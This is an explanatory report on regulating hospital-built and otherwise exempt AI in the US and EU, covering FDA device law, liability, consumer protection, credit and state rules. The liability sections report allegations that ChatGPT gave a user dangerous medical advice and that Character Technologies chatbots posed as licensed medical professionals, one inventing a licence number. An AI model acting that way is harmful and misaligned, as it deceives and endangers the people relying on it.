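The closest AI equivalent of a lab-developed test is a model that a hospital builds and uses on its own patients, since in both cases the organisation that designs the product also uses it. For example, a hospital's data team might train a model on past records to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight, then show its risk scores to ward nurses.

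In a 2025 study in Health Affairs, Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that about half of these had developed some of it themselves.

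Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models locally, as were hospitals with high profit margins. A hospital that can build a model usually has people who can test one. The hospitals least likely to test are those that buy a model and have nobody to check it. But the hospitals reported on their own testing, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at last year's records.

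### When US law treats a hospital as a manufacturer

Software that predicts patient deterioration can be a device whether a company sells it or a hospital writes it, because the legal definition depends on what the software is for. ArentFox Schiff's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* states that there is no general exemption for software used only inside a health system. Hospitals can rely on the decision support exclusion, as companies can. For example, a calculator that estimates the risk of a blood clot and shows its equations is not a device. Whether the maker is a hospital matters for tools that fail the exclusion's four criteria, such as urgent alerts, image analysis and models that doctors cannot review.

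The main exemption for people who make their own devices is in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*. Licensed practitioners, including doctors and dentists, do not have to register with the FDA if they make or alter devices solely for use in their practice. They don't have to submit a 510(k) either, because that requirement applies only to those who must register. The regulation also exempts hospital staff who mainly dispense a "previously manufactured device" or use one to provide a service, but that description does not fit engineers who write a new program.

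Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, describes how the FDA applied the practitioner exemption to apps in 2022. In the agency's example, a doctor creates an app that records a patient's heart signals through a smartphone. The doctor can give it to patients, and colleagues in the same group practice can give it to theirs. The doctor counts as a manufacturer only if they promote the app for general use by other doctors.

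The lawyers think this protects doctors who write software for their own patients, but probably not hospitals that hire engineers to write it. They reason that the FDA leaves practitioners alone because state medical boards already oversee them. Those boards do not review software written by engineers, and some states do not allow corporations to practise medicine. The lawyers also argue that getting doctors' advice during development would not protect a hospital, because companies that sell medical software get the same advice. The firm had filed one of the petitions against the FDA's 2022 decision support guidance, so it was not inclined to interpret the agency's powers broadly.

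The table assumes that the software is a device.

| Who makes or changes the software | Who uses it | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | The doctor's own patients and group practice | Not a manufacturer |
| A doctor | Doctors elsewhere, after promotion | Manufacturer |
| A hospital's engineers, with doctors' advice | The hospital's own wards | Disputed, but probably a manufacturer according to Health Law Advisor |
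| A hospital that alters a purchased product beyond its maker's specifications | The hospital's own wards | Manufacturer, if the FDA applies what it said about medical data systems in 2011 |

Most academic centres consider their own AI exempt because the FDA oversees only firms that market across state lines, Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute. That argument is weak, since under the device law courts must presume a connection with interstate commerce. A better argument is that the 510(k) requirement applies to devices introduced for "commercial distribution". A hospital that runs a model on its own wards does not distribute it, and unlike a laboratory, it rarely charges for the result.

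The FDA has regulated hospitals as manufacturers before, when they began cleaning and reusing single-use devices. Congress endorsed this approach in 2002. A separate exemption for custom devices offers hospitals little help. It covers only devices made for a particular patient or doctor, and only a handful of units a year, so a model that scores every patient on a ward would not qualify.

### Whether the 2025 ruling could reach software

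The judge who struck down the FDA's rule on lab-developed tests held that devices are physical articles and that a laboratory's test is a professional service. Lawyers have drawn two arguments from this ruling that could help software makers, one stronger than the other.

The broader argument is that software can never be a device because it is not physical. The law firm Mintz (2025) warned that the opinion implies this and could lead to a wave of lawsuits aimed at freeing medical software from FDA regulation. Companies usually license software, so the customer does not acquire an item of property. *ClearCorrect*, one of the precedents Papagiannopoulos lists, also helps the argument. In that 2015 decision, a federal appeals court held that digital models of patients' teeth sent over the internet were not "articles" under trade law, and "article" is also the catch-all term in the definition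 of a device.

However, Congress has plainly assumed that software can be a device. The Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software functions from the definition of a device, which would be pointless if no software could meet it. The National Law Review notes that Congress treated standalone software as a device again in 2022. Even the laboratories that won the case did not argue that software cannot be a device. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2024), their trade association told the court that software differs from a laboratory procedure because it is tangible, such as a file that one party transfers to another.

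The narrower argument is that a hospital using its own model is providing care, as a radiologist does when reading an X-ray. Papagiannopoulos expects lawyers to use this reasoning in disputes over decision support and telemedicine. The laboratories' distinction helps hospitals here, because a model used only in the hospital that built it is never transferred to anyone.

The strength of the narrower argument depends on the model. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI that measures features of tissue samples, such as the share of tumour cells that are dividing. If a certified laboratory built such a model and a pathologist checked each result, the model would closely resemble the tests in the ruling. A sepsis alarm that scores every patient every 15 minutes is very different, because no doctor asks for the score and no professional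 produces it.

The judge also relied on Congress having given laboratories their own law, CLIA. Hospital software has no comparable law, so a ruling that removed it from FDA oversight would leave no federal regulator examining how well it works. A court could still rule that way if it thought the device definition was clear, but it could not point to a separate law as the judge did. The claim that all software escapes device law is weak, while the claim that models run by certified laboratories escape it is fairly strong. The case for a typical hospital-built prediction model is somewhere in between, and the ruling does not settle its status.

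### Gottlieb's proposal and the alternatives

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to settle how to regulate AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2026 for a specific legal framework that would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

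The best reason for a separate framework is that full device regulation would stop hospitals from building many useful models. Calderaro and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to develop AI for rare cancers, because there are too few patients to recover the cost of authorisation. For the same reason, promising models built by academic teams may never reach patients. A hospital also needs to adjust its model to its own scanners and patients, and it might not bother if each adjustment required a submission.

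Academic centres also complain about the current uncertainty. The Association of American Medical Colleges raised it with the US health department in February 2026, according to Rosenstein's *AAMC Responds to HHS RFI on Accelerating Use of AI*. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than suppliers of electronic records, even when their models do the same thing.

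The weakness of a framework for academic centres is that it is hard to decide which hospitals it should cover. About half of the hospitals that use predictive AI have built some of it, and many of these hospitals are not academic centres. Congress would also have to decide how to treat models that a centre shares with hospitals it owns or works with. If the limits are too loose, the framework could end up covering national companies, as the LDT exemption did.

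Another option is to copy CLIA, the law on laboratories. Daniel Herman, Jenna Reece and Weissman proposed this in npj Digital Medicine in December 2024, about a week after a group from Utah, Duke and Texas published a similar idea. Herman told Penn LDI that CLIA works because one person is accountable for each laboratory. Its requirements also get stricter as tests become more complex and more likely to harm patients. Herman and colleagues would regulate AI the same way at the places where doctors use it, but they acknowledge that it is unclear who would pay.

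Local checks would suit predictive models better than they suit some laboratory tests. CLIA does not cover clinical validity, but a hospital could assess much of it for a model that predicts deterioration by comparing the predictions with what happened to patients. The comparison is harder once staff act on the scores, because a patient who was treated early and stayed well looks the same as a false alarm.

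Some proposals would centralise oversight instead. Penn LDI has published Bergman's call for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would certify AI that acts autonomously and charge developers fees. Companies could pay these fees more easily than hospitals, which earn little or nothing from the models they build.

### In-house devices in the European Union

European law allows a health institution to make and use its own devices without a notified body, whereas US law leaves the question open. The rule is in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, and the regulation on laboratory tests has an equivalent. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* explains that this covers AI used in diagnosis and treatment, including systems that a hospital makes by modifying or combining existing ones.

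The main conditions are:

- The institution uses the device itself and does not make it on an industrial scale.
- No equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patients.
- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It meets the safety requirements and has a quality management system.
- It publishes a declaration about the device.

MLL in Munich, one of Germany's largest blood-cancer laboratories, has developed a series of AI tests under the laboratory version of this rule, according to Calderaro and colleagues. They propose going beyond the legal minimum in some respects. Laboratories should monitor models for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as scanners, staining methods or patients change. A laboratory using an open-source model should also retrain and validate it until the laboratory is effectively its manufacturer.

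The AI Act also covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use, so an employer that writes its own CV-scoring software has the same high-risk duties as a software company. This rule has less effect on medical devices, because an in-house device needs no outside assessment and so is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Calderaro and colleagues therefore conclude that hospital-built devices do not face the Act's high-risk requirements in the same way as commercial ones.

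A hospital might build one program that grades eczema and another that decides the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The eczema program would probably not be high-risk, although it would be if a company sold it. The emergency program would be high-risk because Annex III lists emergency triage separately. From December 2027 the hospital would have to test and document the emergency program, assess it against the Act and register it. No outsider would examine either program before use.

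The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would loosen several of the conditions. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, explain that hospitals could transfer their devices to other health institutions if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. If a company began selling an equivalent device, the hospital could keep using its own for ten more years. For laboratory tests, the proposal would remove the condition about equivalent products. A draft report in the European Parliament, as it stood in August 2026, would have gone further by dropping the public declaration.

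Freyer and colleagues think these changes would make it more worthwhile for hospitals to invest in their own tools, but they see three problems:

- The conditions would exclude very little software. Every medical device is meant to serve patients' health, so that ground for a transfer is nearly always available, and a hospital can add a feature to argue that no product on the market is equivalent.
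- A hospital's AI could remain in routine use for ten years without the outside assessment that its commercial competitors need.
- A company could supply software to hospitals that put it into service under their own responsibility, and so reach patients without an assessment of its own.

One of the writers works for Philips, which sells medical devices and would face competition from hospital-built ones. But the third problem has a close precedent, because the FDA suspected companies of wrongly offering some tests as lab-developed tests.

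### The exemptions compared

The table compares the exemptions with LDTs. It leaves out radiology software, because the FDA refused the exemption that Harrison.ai wanted.

| Exemption | Who created it | Who decides that a product qualifies | Can anyone count the exempt products? | What would it take to close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-developed tests | The FDA by practice, then a court by interpreting the statute | The laboratory | Only by estimate (about 79,000 in 2024) | Probably an act of Congress |
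| Hospital-built AI in the US | Mostly hospitals' own reading of the law | The hospital | No, because surveys count hospitals and not models | A clear FDA position, which a court might reject |
| Clinical decision support | Congress | The maker | No | An act of Congress, or an FDA order for each function |
| Single recommendations in decision support | The FDA, in guidance | The maker | No | New guidance |
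| Wellness wearables | The FDA, in guidance | The maker | No | New guidance |
| General-purpose chatbots | Nobody directly, as it follows from the intended-use test | The developer, through its claims | The chatbots are well known, but nobody lists their medical uses | An FDA decision to look beyond claims, or an act of Congress |
| EU systems self-classified as not high-risk | EU legislators | The provider | Yes, from the EU register, though part of it is closed to the public | Removal of a condition by the Commission, or a change in the law |
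| EU systems on sale before the high-risk rules start | EU legislators | The provider, who judges whether later changes are significant | No | A change in the law, except for public authorities' systems, which must comply by August 2030 |
| EU in-house devices | EU legislators | The health institution | Partly, from hospitals' declarations | A change in the law |
| Generative AI in bank guidance | Three US agencies | The bank | Not publicly, though examiners can ask each bank | New guidance |

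In every row, the organisation that benefits makes the first decision, so the AI exemptions share the feature of LDTs that critics disliked most. They differ much more in whether anyone can check that decision. The EU register should make checking possible for the Article 6(3) exemption. The FDA had no register of LDTs, but it could at least start from the laboratories, which all need federal certificates. It has no similar starting point for decision support software, because makers don't need a certificate to write it.

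### Where the analogy fails

Congress wrote the decision support exclusion into the statute, whereas the FDA created the exemption for lab-developed tests (LDTs) by choosing not to enforce the law. The FDA therefore cannot announce that it has reconsidered the exclusion, as it did with the LDT exemption in 2010. It can read the exclusion's four criteria strictly, but courts no longer have to defer to its reading. In comments to the FDA, the American Hospital Association described the exclusion as a way to deter over-regulation while preserving the agency's authority over software that replaces a clinician's judgement.

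The FDA can issue a formal order to bring a dangerous decision support function back under device law. Since the 2025 ruling, it has had no similar way to deal with a single dangerous lab-developed test, unless it can act against the kits and components involved.

The FDA's policies on single recommendations and wellness wearables most resemble its old treatment of LDTs. Under both, the FDA tolerates products it believes it could regulate. The history of LDTs suggests that such leniency becomes harder to withdraw over time. A developer could also sue, as the laboratories did, for a ruling that software giving a single recommendation meets the statutory test, which would turn the FDA's tolerance into a legal right.

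Several of the AI exemptions depend on what a maker says about its product. LDT status is also harder to obtain by careful wording, because it depends on where a laboratory designs and runs a test, which an inspector can verify. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) reports that some manufacturers design tools to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding medical claims or presenting them as wellness products. It also reports that others have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation. Closing these routes would therefore not necessarily bring every product into review.

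Laboratories also have their own regulator, whose inspectors uncovered the problems at Theranos. Most makers of exempt AI have no equivalent regulator. Banks come closest, because supervisors can examine the whole bank even when no guidance covers a particular tool.

Finally, software can spread and change much faster than a lab test. An LDT stays in one laboratory, whose staff have to process every sample sent there. A software supplier can install the same model in hundreds of hospitals, as Epic did with its sepsis model, and later replace it in all of them. A fault then affects every site, but evaluating the model at one site gives little information about its accuracy at the others, because accuracy depends on local patients and records. A laboratory's own validation at least covers the place where it runs the test.

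Speed also has advantages, because a supplier can correct a fault everywhere with one update. Software can also record every prediction it makes, which should make it cheaper to monitor than a laboratory test, but the record helps only if someone compares the predictions with patients' outcomes. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that research has to keep up with deployment now that the FDA has relaxed its requirements.

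## What still applies to exempt products

Software that skips pre-market review is still subject to other controls. A hospital can refuse to buy it, an injured patient can sue over it, and a state may be able to fine its maker. But most of these controls apply only once people are using the product, and the federal government weakened two of them in 2026.

| Control | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
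| Disclosure rules for health record software | A federal health technology office | Before and during use, until 28 December 2026 |
| Malpractice and product liability suits | The injured person or their family | After an injury |
| Law on unfair and deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission | After a company makes a misleading claim or causes harm |
| Credit notices and fair-lending law | The lender, then applicants and regulators | After a refusal |
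| State AI and licensing laws | Mostly attorneys general and licensing boards | Mostly during use |
| Purchasing checks and voluntary accreditation | The customer | Before purchase and during use |

### The model information that hospitals will lose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Developers don't have to take part, but hospitals rely on certified software to join Medicare's interoperability programmes. Certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals when the department announced new transparency rules for them, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

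ONC (2024) made those rules in a regulation known as HTI-1. From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool and manage its risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the facts, including who developed and funded the tool, what data was used to train and test it, and its out-of-scope uses. The rule applied whether or not the FDA considered the tool a device, so it gave hospitals information about software that no regulator had reviewed. But it set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly.

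A new rule, HTI-5, ends both duties on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final version removes only 14. The rule still drops the model information and risk management duties.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department expects the whole HTI-5 rule to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted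 several of its recommendations.

Many of the public comments opposed removing the information, and some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, though ONC is probably right that few doctors read it at the bedside. ONC's appeal to the FDA is even weaker, because Congress removed much decision support software from the FDA's authority. The discrimination rule cannot fill that gap, because it binds health care providers, and a model that misses sepsis equally often in every group of patients would not violate it.

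### Lawsuits over AI advice

US malpractice law holds doctors responsible for their decisions whether or not they used AI, though hospitals can be liable too, according to AJMC (2026). Shryock (2026), in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, reports that state laws and medical boards increasingly hold clinicians ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Doctors can therefore be blamed for following bad advice, and research described by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* suggests that rejecting advice also carries legal risk. Bettelheim reports that doctors want protection from liability for AI mistakes.

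Suing the software company is harder. Strict product liability lets a plaintiff win by showing a product was defective, without proving its maker was careless. But Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives information or advice.

The closest decided case involves older screening software. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), Alicia Sampson sued a family medicine clinic after the death of Josh Sampson, a patient. She also sued HeartWise, which developed the heart disease prevention program the clinic had licensed. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed because, according to Hogan Lovells, the licence left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so HeartWise owed no duty of care on those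 matters. But the Alabama Supreme Court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Josh had reasonably relied on the company's statements about its program (Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*).

This reasoning favours the makers of exempt decision support software, because they must already intend doctors to review each recommendation. A maker that writes the same division of responsibility into its licence may also gain a defence against negligence claims. Most of the legal risk then falls on the doctor, whose review is often a weak safeguard. Makers can still be liable if they exaggerate what their software can do.

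Patients can also bring claims against the hospital and then the software company. Crowell & Moring describes a surgical patient who suffered brain damage after a drop in blood oxygen went undetected. The patient settled with the hospital and a physician, then sued Cerner, which supplied the hospital's software, alleging that a design defect had delayed the monitoring.

With chatbots, there may be no doctor to share the blame. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a pastor filed in San Francisco on 21 July 2026. According to the complaint, ChatGPT began advising Winters in June 2024, diagnosed a nervous system disorder, wrote a recovery plan and repeatedly said that symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Doctors attributed it to long immobility from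 following the advice.

Winters's eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. The suit also asks the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it, which would be a kind of outside review after launch. The court has combined the case with other suits over ChatGPT and has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

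In an earlier case, over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida rejected a free-speech defence by the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, in May 2025. The company and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026. Settlements compensate the families but give other courts no ruling on whether the product was defective.

A chatbot user knows what the software said and can often produce a record of the conversation, but a patient whose doctor relied on a risk score may never learn that the score existed.

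### Deceptive claims and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a product is a medical device. It treats a health claim as deceptive if the company lacks adequate scientific evidence for it. The maker of a wellness wristband therefore needs evidence for any accuracy claim it advertises, even though the FDA never asks to see that evidence. In April 2025 the FTC acted on an accuracy claim by Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

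The agency can also act when a product causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came more than three years after the company stopped using it.

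The FTC does not examine products before sale, generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the basic prohibition, and has no power over banks. It can demand information without accusing anyone, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The limited claims that keep a product outside device law also give the FTC little to challenge as deceptive, although the agency could still argue that the product is unfair.

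### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so a bank must meet it even when it uses generative AI, which the regulators' model guidance does not cover.

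A notice helps people correct mistakes in their records, but it does not expose every error the software makes. When the language-model agent left out an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment, for example, the lender could truthfully give the missed payment as its reason. The applicant might then assume that the underwriter had read the letter and not believed it.

One applicant's notice also cannot show that a model treats a whole group worse. Regulators used to look for this by applying disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. The principle suits AI models well because a model that never sees an applicant's race can still use data that correlates with it, without anyone intending to discriminate.

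The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abandoned the disparate-impact principle for this statute in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule mostly confirmed existing practice. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

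Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. A mortgage model can therefore face a federal disparate impact challenge that a credit card model with the same pattern of refusals may not. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of ECOA. They no longer have to defer to it, so a rejected borrower could ask a judge to allow a disparate impact claim under that law.

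### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

Colorado came closest to giving the United States an equivalent of the EU's high-risk category. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care from developers and users of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments. Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

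Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. Companies must be open about these tools, document them and respect certain consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so people treated unfairly by a tool cannot sue under it.

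According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law also voids contract clauses that make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools. A supplier and its customer will find it harder to shift that risk onto each other, which may lead each to check its own part.

Colorado weakened its law without a court order, after months of federal opposition and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuit is still pending and could delay the start date. The wider federal campaign against state AI laws includes an executive order of December 2025, a litigation task force at the Justice Department and a White House proposal of March 2026. According to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, none of these overrides a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that, and neither had done so by June 2026.

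State laws on AI in health care are narrower. Illinois restricts AI therapy without a licensed professional, and Oregon bars AI from using protected titles such as "nurse". Alabama has required health insurers since October 2026 to certify that they monitor the accuracy of AI used in prior authorisation, the process of approving treatment before paying for it. These laws do not require anyone outside the company to test the AI before it is used.

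States can also use older laws. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals and that one had invented a licence number. This approach works against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, but not against one that gives the same bad advice after a disclaimer.

### What hospitals and other customers can check

Customers are the only group in the table who can reliably stop a product before anyone uses it. A hospital can ask for validation data, run the model silently on its own patients and refuse to buy it. Shryock advises buyers to check a supplier's validation history and operational maturity, because many suppliers are start-ups. Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals that want the 31 disclosures will also need to write them into their contracts and ask again after each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large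 health system may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital probably won't.

Voluntary accreditation could give smaller buyers a ready-made list of questions. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation, but it recommends that they set up governance, test for bias, monitor performance, train staff and report AI safety problems confidentially to independent organisations.

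Medicare's experience shows why a customer should keep checking an AI product after buying it. Its WISeR pilot uses AI suppliers to screen requests for treatment in six states. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

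The pilot's suppliers earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care, so they had no financial reason to look for wrongful denials. Medicare could see the problem because it kept the AI's answers alongside the clinicians'. The public learned about it only because someone sued for the records.

### Harm that nobody counts

Hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but they don't have to report those linked to software outside the device definition. If such software misses a deteriorating patient, the hospital may record a late diagnosis without mentioning the software.

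Researchers could count recalls of cleared AI devices because the FDA keeps lists of both devices and recalls. Without such lists, nobody can calculate a comparable rate for exempt software. Few known injuries could mean that the software is safe or that nobody has connected it with the injuries it caused.

Pooling reports matters because one hospital often cannot detect a decline in a model's performance. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60% of them, or 30. If an update lowers the rate to 50%, the model catches about 25. The monthly figure often varies by three or four cases by chance, so staff could easily miss the change. Across 200 such hospitals, the model would catch 5,000 cases a month instead of 6,000, a drop far too large to be chance. The supplier might notice the drop if it collected the results, but no rule requires it to.

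### Whether acting afterwards is enough

Defenders of after-the-fact control have several good arguments. Lawsuits and consumer law address actual harm rather than harm a reviewer fears, and they cover products that the exemptions' writers did not foresee. Companies that expect to be sued also have a reason to test early, and they can fix faults quickly and on a large scale. In May 2026, OpenAI said its new GPT-5.5 Instant model had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release the improvement.

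More legal pressure can also harm patients if fear of liability keeps hospitals from adopting useful software. According to a brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, older decision support tools have helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims.

The main objection is that software can repeat an error many times before anyone corrects it. A tool that answers a million medical questions a month and gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000 would give 1,000 dangerous answers a month. In the Winters case, 25 months passed between the first advice and the lawsuit, long enough for such a tool to give 25,000 dangerous answers before any judge looked at it. Testers who tried 3,000 typical questions before the tool went on the market would have had about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

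Deterrence also works only if the company expects to pay. If doctors get the liability shield they want and courts continue to honour licences like HeartWise's, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. Legislators who protect doctors would need to make someone else responsible.

The case for after-the-fact control is strongest when victims can recognise a serious error and trace it to the product, as chatbot users sometimes can. It is much weaker for a job applicant who was wrongly rejected, or a patient whose late diagnosis looks like bad luck. Mandatory incident reports would let regulators and courts act sooner on later injuries, though they would not prevent the first ones. Opponents of pre-market review therefore have as much reason to want these reports as supporters do.
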